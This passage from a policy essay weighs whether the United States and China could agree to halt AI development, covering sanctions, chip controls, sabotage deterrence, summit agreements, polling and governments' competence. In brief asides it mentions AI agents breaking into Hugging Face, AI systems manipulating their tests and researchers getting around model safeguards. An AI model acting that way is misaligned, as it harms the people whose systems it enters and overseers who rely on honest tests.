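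Penalties work only if governments are willing to impose them and the country that cheats cares about them. North Korea built more bombs after the UN imposed sanctions over its first nuclear test in 2006. The United States and China are much harder to punish because so many other countries depend on trade with them. Either might also accept heavy economic losses if it expected superintelligence to make it dominant.

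Cutting off the supply of chips would hurt an AI project more directly. It would be very effective against countries that make no advanced chips, and for a while it would limit China too. The Institute for Progress expected China to produce only 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. But a country could keep using the chips it already had, and a government preparing to cheat could stockpile more before it began. In May 2026 the American government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 for each, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. Beijing has limited such imports, so the companies may have bought far fewer.

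### The threat of sabotage

If sanctions were too slow, a government could try to disable a rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China already have reason to expect this from each other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, had told Trump weeks before it was published that America must win the AI war.

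"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose one country is close to building superintelligence. It may be able to dominate its rival if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. The paper argues that because either outcome threatens the rival's survival, the rival will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since each country can foresee this, neither should try to build superintelligence alone.

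The methods range from spying and secret interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think attack is much easier than defence. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies or hackers could still get in. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* provides some independent support. It describes a 2025 report that found relatively cheap attacks could disable leading American data centres for months.

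Critics object that the threat has no clear red line. A nuclear attack during the Cold War would have been unmistakable, but an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, often in buildings that also serve ordinary customers. A country might cross its rival's line without knowing it, or a nervous rival might attack a harmless data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge the problem and list defining "escalation thresholds" among the difficult tasks that remain.

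Secrecy makes the threat less effective too. They point out that training runs often go wrong anyway, so a covert attack can pass for an ordinary fault and cause little diplomatic trouble. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a fault has no new reason to stop, and may restart the run. To deter that government, the attacker has to make known that it is willing to attack.

Open attacks could lead to war. The United States or China might retaliate for a strike on its territory, and both have nuclear weapons. If a leader doubts that the rival would risk war, the threat of an attack won't deter that leader. But if both sides take the threat seriously, each may want to strike early, before the other's project is finished or better protected. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree in advance on the steps of escalation and to put data centres far from cities. That would reduce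 the danger to civilians, but a government could still misread an attack in a crisis.

They say deterrence can work without long treaty negotiations, and they dismiss a voluntary halt that lacks verification and the threat of force. Yet their plan contains much of what a treaty would provide. They want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, formal understandings against fortifying data centres, and perhaps switches that let countries jointly shut projects down. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

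The threat of sabotage therefore works better as support for a treaty than as a replacement for one. A treaty would give both sides the same red line, such as a limit on training, and a way to show that they had not crossed it. The threat of sabotage would give them a reason to accept inspections. Scher and his co-authors combine the two in their draft treaty, which would let members act against a dangerous project even in a country that had left the treaty. But the draft would also let the United States and China each veto surprise inspections of their own territory. If one of them did so, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence, which might be wrong, to decide whether to attack.

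## Do the American and Chinese governments want an agreement?

Both governments want to keep talking about AI, and both say that people must stay in control of it. Neither has said that it wants to slow or halt AI development. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their governments agreed in writing to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about incidents. Nothing they have published restricts what companies may build.

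### What American leaders say

Trump talks about AI mainly as a contest that America is winning. In mid-September, days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that only China was happy about it, CBS News reported. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Trump said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He added that China took the same position.

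After the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he put the American lead at a year or more and said some people thought it was two. Most measurements put it at three to nine months. If he believes his own figure, he has room to be more cautious than Amodei, who wants to use part of a smaller lead for safety work. But Trump cited the lead as a reason to keep going and to share nothing with China.

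Trump's remarks in November were more mixed. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but also said the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.) He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Back at the White House, he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

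Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gives a defensive reason for racing. "We must stay ahead," he told CNBC on 20 November, saying that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. A better model may well help to stop hackers who use a worse one. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models, and an American lead does not protect against accidents with America's own systems.

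Members of Congress disagree. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that he compared it to the missile treaty Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, has also called for a pause and a ban. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, though, so for now Sanders and Ansari can do little more than press Trump to pursue one.

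### What Chinese leaders say

Xi has spoken about the danger much more directly than Trump has. In June 2026 he warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he said countries had to work together to keep it under human control. He repeated the point at the White House in September and again in Shenzhen, where he asked for closer coordination with the United States on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Two Chinese agencies, one for technical standards and one for the internet, have also acknowledged that AI could escape human control.

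But the Chinese government doesn't accept that the answer is to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing sees calls for a slower pace as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". When reporters asked about Amodei's essay, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation, and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. A few days earlier, the commerce ministry had accused the United States of trying to monopolise computing power.

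The state newspaper China Daily was blunter, calling the American companies' plan a coordinated play to "blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the newspaper also objected that a global safety framework without China would not be global. In the same article, China Daily called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

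This suspicion has some basis. Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they would have room to pace themselves. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the Americans wanted to slow down while keeping China behind.

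Trump thinks that slowing down would help China, while Beijing thinks it would help the United States. They can both be right, because they have different plans in mind. Trump seems to be thinking of an American slowdown that China ignores, while Beijing is thinking of one that comes with chip controls and leaves China permanently behind. A halt that both countries obeyed would deal with Trump's objection but only partly with Beijing's, since the United States would keep its better models.

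### What the two governments have agreed

The agreements so far are a mixture of joint commitments, one side's summaries and remarks to journalists.

| Date | What the leaders agreed | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | People, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons | White House statement, which the official Chinese summary echoed |
| May 2026 | The governments should hold talks on AI | Chinese foreign ministry |
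| September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Written summaries from both governments |
| November 2026 | People should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" and moderate regulation | Trump's remarks to journalists |
| November 2026 | More cooperation on AI | Chinese summary of the meeting |

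The September agreement is the firmest of those from 2026, because the two governments published nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side. Both establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses the term AI.

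Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two governments could use such a channel, each would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could be one such incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

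Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither government could use it to verify the other's claims, because each would decide what to tell the other. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals, and less than two months later they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Both agreements followed from the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, and the hotline did not produce the treaty. Washington and Beijing have had no comparable fright over AI.

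The understanding about military AI is much less definite. According to VOA, it appears in no written statement from the Shenzhen talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Bessent's short description leaves its scope unclear. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", which would cover far fewer cases. He also said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, so he evidently did not expect it to slow anyone down.

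Apart from this, there was no major breakthrough in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The 2024 nuclear understanding was at least in writing, but it was an easy promise because neither country wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported at the time that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

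The two governments also seem to want different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the 2024 round partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while the American side treated it as a matter of national security and technology. Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the new talks because it was afraid of losing its lead. Tsinghua CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments matched their policies to their stated aims.

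Many specialists who want the talks to succeed advise limiting their scope. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical good practice on subjects such as cybersecurity and the misuse of AI to make weapons, while leaving out export controls and anything resembling arms control. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown "might not be the right frame" for engaging China's companies and government. She suggested low-level technical talks and joint work to keep AI away from terrorists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own sake, whatever the other does.

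These proposals are realistic because they require neither side to give up anything it values. For the same reason, they would do little to reduce the danger that a treaty is meant to remove, since each country could share its cybersecurity advice faithfully and still build an uncontrollable superintelligence.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to move faster without the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The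 United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year to manage AI's risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He cannot force them to, and the United States and China can each veto any binding decision of the UN Security Council. Trump had rejected "globalist regulation" days earlier. Xi's calls for international cooperation sound closer to what Guterres wants, but general support for a framework commits China to very little.

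### What the public thinks

Americans generally favour slowing AI development, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023 YouGov told about 20,000 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% said yes, though the introduction probably led some people to that answer. That month the research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 adults a differently worded question and estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

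In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would eventually accept such AI with people who never would, so it does not show majority support for a permanent ban. All three polls predate the Hugging Face break-in. Support might fall if pollsters added that China would continue developing the technology.

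No reliable poll seems to have asked people in China about a halt. The nearest evidence is a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which 83% of respondents in China said that products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. But Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the population as a whole. People can also like today's AI products without wanting superintelligence.

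### Does distrust rule out a deal?

Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies in Singapore, told the BBC that an AI deal between Washington and Beijing would be "next to impossible", Common Dreams reported. He thinks both governments treat AI as part of their core national security and so won't cooperate to slow it down. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

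Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks that the United States and China can agree without trusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests that they negotiate when to slow down instead of how fast to go. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, AI systems getting better at manipulating their tests, or a sudden rise in the use of chips. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause particular kinds of work. She accepts that some cheating would go unnoticed, and wants cheating to have enough risks and drawbacks that complying is the better choice.

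Her plan suits governments that disagree about how near the danger is, because a government that thinks it is remote can expect never to have to brake. But someone has to judge whether the signs have appeared. Anthropic had trouble telling when its own models had crossed its thresholds, and a foreign government would know less and have more reason to dispute the finding. One of the signs may already be here, since Amodei says AI has begun to speed up AI research. Governments would be less willing to adopt that sign as a trigger because they might have to brake at once.

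Past treaties support Wagman on the narrower point about trust. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the missile treaty four years later. The two governments still distrusted each other and argued at length about inspections, but by then both wanted to get rid of the missiles.

In the trust game described earlier, the more a country fears catastrophe, the less sure it has to be that its rival will pause too. This also suggests that distrust is not the main obstacle to an agreement. Governments that were frightened enough could make a deal with very little trust in each other, especially if inspectors could catch most cheating.

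The public record does not show that much fear in Washington. In a trust game, each country must prefer joint restraint to racing ahead alone, and Trump talks as though he would rather win even if China stopped. Xi's warnings suggest that he might prefer joint restraint, but he has not said that China would stop if the United States did. Neither government seems to expect the other to hold back, and neither has accepted the inspections that could change that expectation. The two governments do have regular contact, which helped people cooperate in the laboratory games, and they agree in principle that AI must not escape human control.

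Public statements are imperfect evidence of what leaders would accept. A president who wants concessions has reason to sound willing to race, and one who wants to seem responsible has reason to warn about the dangers. An offer to stop if the other side also stops would be better evidence. Anthropic has come close to making such an offer to its competitors, but neither Trump nor Xi appears to have publicly made one to the other.

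## How competent must governments be for a treaty to work?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a treaty mainly requires governments to understand the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, they argue that any country that seriously understood this danger would want to sign a ban and help enforce it, because its leaders would fear for their own lives. They point out that even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them, because it knows nobody wins a nuclear war.

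A government is minimally competent if it can understand the danger, control the firms on its territory, judge whether other countries are complying, and keep its promises after a change of leader. No treaty would last long if the main parties lacked any of these abilities.

### Recognising the danger

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people who expect countries to break a ban are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that such leaders might gamble, but they think building powerful AI would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, countries do better by keeping to the ban. In the earlier example of two equal countries, once the chance that racing ends in catastrophe passes 60%, each does better by pausing whatever the other does, even if it thinks extinction is no worse than defeat.

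The median AI researcher puts the chance of such an outcome at only 10%. If an official took that as the risk of racing, the answer in the same example would be much less certain. A country should then pause regardless of what its rival does only if the gap between defeat and extinction is at least 12.5 times the gap between victory and defeat. If it is less than 2.75 times, the country should race regardless. A president could therefore read the surveys carefully, believe them, and still accept a 10% risk to beat China. Yudkowsky and Soares use "understand" to mean something close to agreeing with them, and this is the weakest part of their claim.

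Governments have responded faster to dangers that someone can demonstrate. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was very good at hacking. By June, President Trump, who had promised to remove obstacles to AI, had signed an order for the government to review frontier models before release. But nobody can demonstrate losing control of a superintelligence before one exists, so officials have to rely on expert judgement. Governments need their own experts, because the companies that know most about the danger also have products to sell.

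The American government has such experts but has not treated them well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models before release. In April 2026, days after a former Anthropic researcher became its head, the White House asked him to resign. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models.

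Money is short too. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, less than the $25 million that Scott Alexander allowed for one large company's safety tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American codes, is far larger. But it had lost about 2,000 people, roughly 5% of its staff, by the end of 2025, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Defense One*.

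### Controlling companies at home

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving foreigners, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

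The American government can evidently take a frontier model off the market with a single letter. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases. By then OpenAI had also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

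Its legal basis is weaker. Ten days before the letter, Trump's order had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would immediately block a licensing scheme that Congress had not authorized. The Commerce Department relied on export law instead, but Mondaq calls the use of that law against an AI model novel. The letter also stopped people from using the models, whereas a halt would have to stop companies from training new ones.

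The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) warns that a president with this power could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. The think tank has long opposed Trump but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to require public disclosure and let companies appeal to the courts. Disclosure would also matter to a treaty partner, because Beijing could not trust a limit it was not allowed to read, and the administration has kept its rules for reviewing models secret.

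The White House also has a public system, which is much gentler than this secret one. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord with Trump, who called its standards "morally binding", CBS News reported. In December the companies agreed to deadlines for carrying it out. By 31 December each should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to have had a board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The government's AI task force has no announced role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

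Companies have an uneven record with promises like these. Sixteen signed voluntary commitments that the Biden White House introduced in 2023. When researchers later scored the companies on what they had publicly done, OpenAI got 83% and Apple 13%. Some low scorers may have done more than they published, but a foreign government would have the same trouble finding out.

Congress could give the government firmer powers. The table compares four proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026.

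| Proposal | What it would allow or require | Main weakness as a basis for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Outside evaluation, and a government power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Approval comes at release, after training |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start after 18 months |
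| Sanders and Casar's ban | A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence | A very broad definition |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three bills. It would in effect let CAISI forbid fully automated AI research, and the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately. The ban on superintelligence proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. But the two lawmakers define superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That definition would also cover AGI, and companies would probably argue in court about whether their existing models met it.

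Congress is slow even when the parties agree. A House committee approved much of a bipartisan AI package in July 2026, but none of it had reached the House floor by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the package, called this "a frustratingly slow process". If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028, so the emergency powers are the part that matters most for a treaty.

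The Chinese government can act against its companies with far less legal difficulty. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a large financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the Chinese public.

But a government can have power over companies without knowing what they do, as the illicit production of an ozone-destroying gas in eastern China showed. And once a company has published a model for anyone to download, the Chinese government cannot withdraw it the way the US government withdrew Fable.

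### The cryptography warning

While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and told the American government. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. According to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), The New York Times reported the next day that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to small teams in close contact with the agency.

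In a joint statement published on OpenAI's website on 5 December, the companies did not mention the request or announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but added that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". The news agency AFP took this to mean that the research was continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026), though the companies did not say so explicitly.

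Their argument is the third premise of the race argument, that holding back will not stop a rival. It is stronger for codes than for superintelligence, which is not a danger until somebody builds it. The weaknesses in the codes exist whether or not anyone looks for them, so finding them early gives people time to switch to safer codes.

The government seems to have responded quickly, but outsiders can't tell how quickly because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries. Officials also didn't have to take the warning on trust, because Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

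The government had used export law to force Anthropic's released models offline, but as far as the public record shows, it could only ask the companies to pause internal research. A halt would depend on stopping that research. Freedom Bunker also relays an Axios report that the NSA vets unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, so the government may have more influence in private. But intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the cryptography work, so the request to pause is evidence that the government will slow research to protect national security, not that it would do so as part of a bargain with China.

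### Judging other countries

The United States has struggled to keep advanced chips out of China, which gives some idea of how well it could detect cheating on a treaty. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which implies a trade worth about $20 billion at 2025 prices. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, had a 2025 budget of about $191 million, roughly a hundredth as much.

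More money would not have solved every enforcement problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. Lawyers for Nvidia, which supplied Megaspeed, contacted the agents, and the case then passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies only on 23 November 2026, after The New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials regarded a former executive as a Chinese asset.

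By May 2026, the department had meanwhile approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. But officials had approved sales on about the same scale as the smuggling they were supposed to prevent. The government had not decided whether China should have the chips at all, and enlarging the enforcement office could not have settled that question.

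A treaty would be easier to police than American export controls in one important respect, because China would have promised to declare its chips and admit inspectors, whereas it has no reason to help enforce the controls. The United States could also tolerate missing some smaller sites for a while, because they would need years to finish a very large training run. But a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could finish one in only about four months, and finding it in time would require much better investigative work than was done in the Megaspeed case.

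A competent government must also avoid the mistake American officials made about Iraq, when they saw a secret weapons programme that did not exist. An AI treaty would produce plenty of ambiguous evidence, such as unexplained power use or a missing shipment of chips. Analysts would need enough independence to tell a suspicious president that there was probably no secret project.

### Keeping promises

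American AI policy has not survived changes of president. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A formal treaty would be harder to undo, but it needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The November 2026 elections left Democrats with 56 of 100 Senate seats, so a treaty would need 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran over its nuclear programme in 2015, but Trump abandoned that agreement three years later.

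Xi faces no election and no term limit, so he could keep a promise longer than an American president can. But a promise that rests on one man may not outlive him, and no independent court could hold him to it. China has also disowned an agreement that became inconvenient. In 2017 its foreign ministry said that the 1984 declaration with Britain on Hong Kong's future no longer had practical significance.

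Rivals have kept some agreements for decades. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted through five changes of American president and the collapse of the Soviet Union, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

For an AI treaty to work, leaving it must be slow and visible enough for the other countries to respond, but leaders need not be able to bind their successors forever. A year's notice is of little use if a government can break the treaty within days using its registered chips. If the chips needed regular approval from several countries to keep working, a new leader who wanted to race would first have to replace them. The treaty would then depend less on anyone's character, though a government might refuse to agree to it for that reason.

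### Which governments have to be competent

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect every government to understand the danger. They argue that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all made clear that they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a leader who disagreed would probably not want to test them. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military force as a last resort, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. That precedent applies to countries without nuclear weapons. No coalition could safely strike the United States or China, so these two governments need all four abilities.

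The countries that supply the chip industry can manage with less competent governments. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have to control what their companies export, which they already do to some extent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to outsiders, so that more countries want to join. He wants this coalition to keep democracies ahead, but countries that wanted a halt could use their control over chips in the same way.

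Countries with large data centres matter too, because chips can still be moved after they leave the factory. On the day the Commerce Department restricted Megaspeed, it also restricted six other companies in Southeast Asia. Governments there would have to know which chips are on their territory and let inspectors see them. Most other countries have too few chips to build anything dangerous and could be badly governed without endangering the treaty.

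If training methods kept improving, smaller and smaller groups of chips would become dangerous. Far more governments would soon have to control what happened on their territory, including some that cannot control much now. The ban on AI research is meant to delay this, so it matters even to a treaty between a few capable states.

### Capable governments might race instead

A government able to enforce a halt could also take over AI development, because it would know where the chips were, have its own people inside the companies and have the legal power to give the companies orders. Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power for any nation. He compares a country three years behind in AI with medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. An official who believed this might well prefer to run the companies' projects instead of closing them. The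 commission that recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI was proposing something like this.

Recent events give this objection some support. When Mythos showed how useful AI could be for hacking, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it. Washington restricted who could use the model but did not stop Anthropic from building better ones. Both governments saw how powerful the technology was and tried to secure it for themselves. A capable government could be more dangerous than a weak one if it believed that the winner of the race would gain an advantage but not that people could lose control of the AI. It could spend far more on the race and keep its work far more secret.

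Government control would make a treaty easier in one way, because a single national project has no domestic competitors. Two leaders could stop their projects without worrying about what other companies at home would do. But secrecy would make it harder for each to see that the other had stopped, and military plans would depend on the projects' results. It is therefore safer for a government to gain stronger powers over AI companies through a law that limits those powers and lets courts and legislators check their use than to take them in secret during an emergency.

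### The lowest standard

The evidence supports a fairly modest standard of competence for the two leading powers. The table gives the standard, with a rough judgement of each government in late 2026.

| Ability | Lowest standard | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the danger | Can check companies' warnings, and prefers a joint halt to winning a race | Has the experts, but not the preference | Has warned of the danger, but has not offered to stop |
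| Controlling firms | Can locate large groups of chips and stop a training run within days | Has stopped the use of models, but has no clear law on training | Probably able to |
| Judging others | Can find 100,000 hidden H100s within four months, and accept evidence of compliance | Probably able to with inspections | Unclear |
| Keeping promises | Cannot leave faster than the others can respond | Not yet | Not yet |

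The time allowed for finding hidden chips is based on a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and today's training methods, so it would shrink as those methods improved.

Neither government meets the standard yet, but both could get most of what they lack. Congress could pass the emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act without the rest of the act, and the two countries could negotiate over inspections and controls on chips. It is much less clear what would make an American president prefer a joint halt to winning the race. Yudkowsky and Soares expect their argument to persuade leaders who take the time to follow it. So far, though, governments have responded more to demonstrations than to arguments, and a convincing demonstration that people had lost control of an AI might come too late to be useful.
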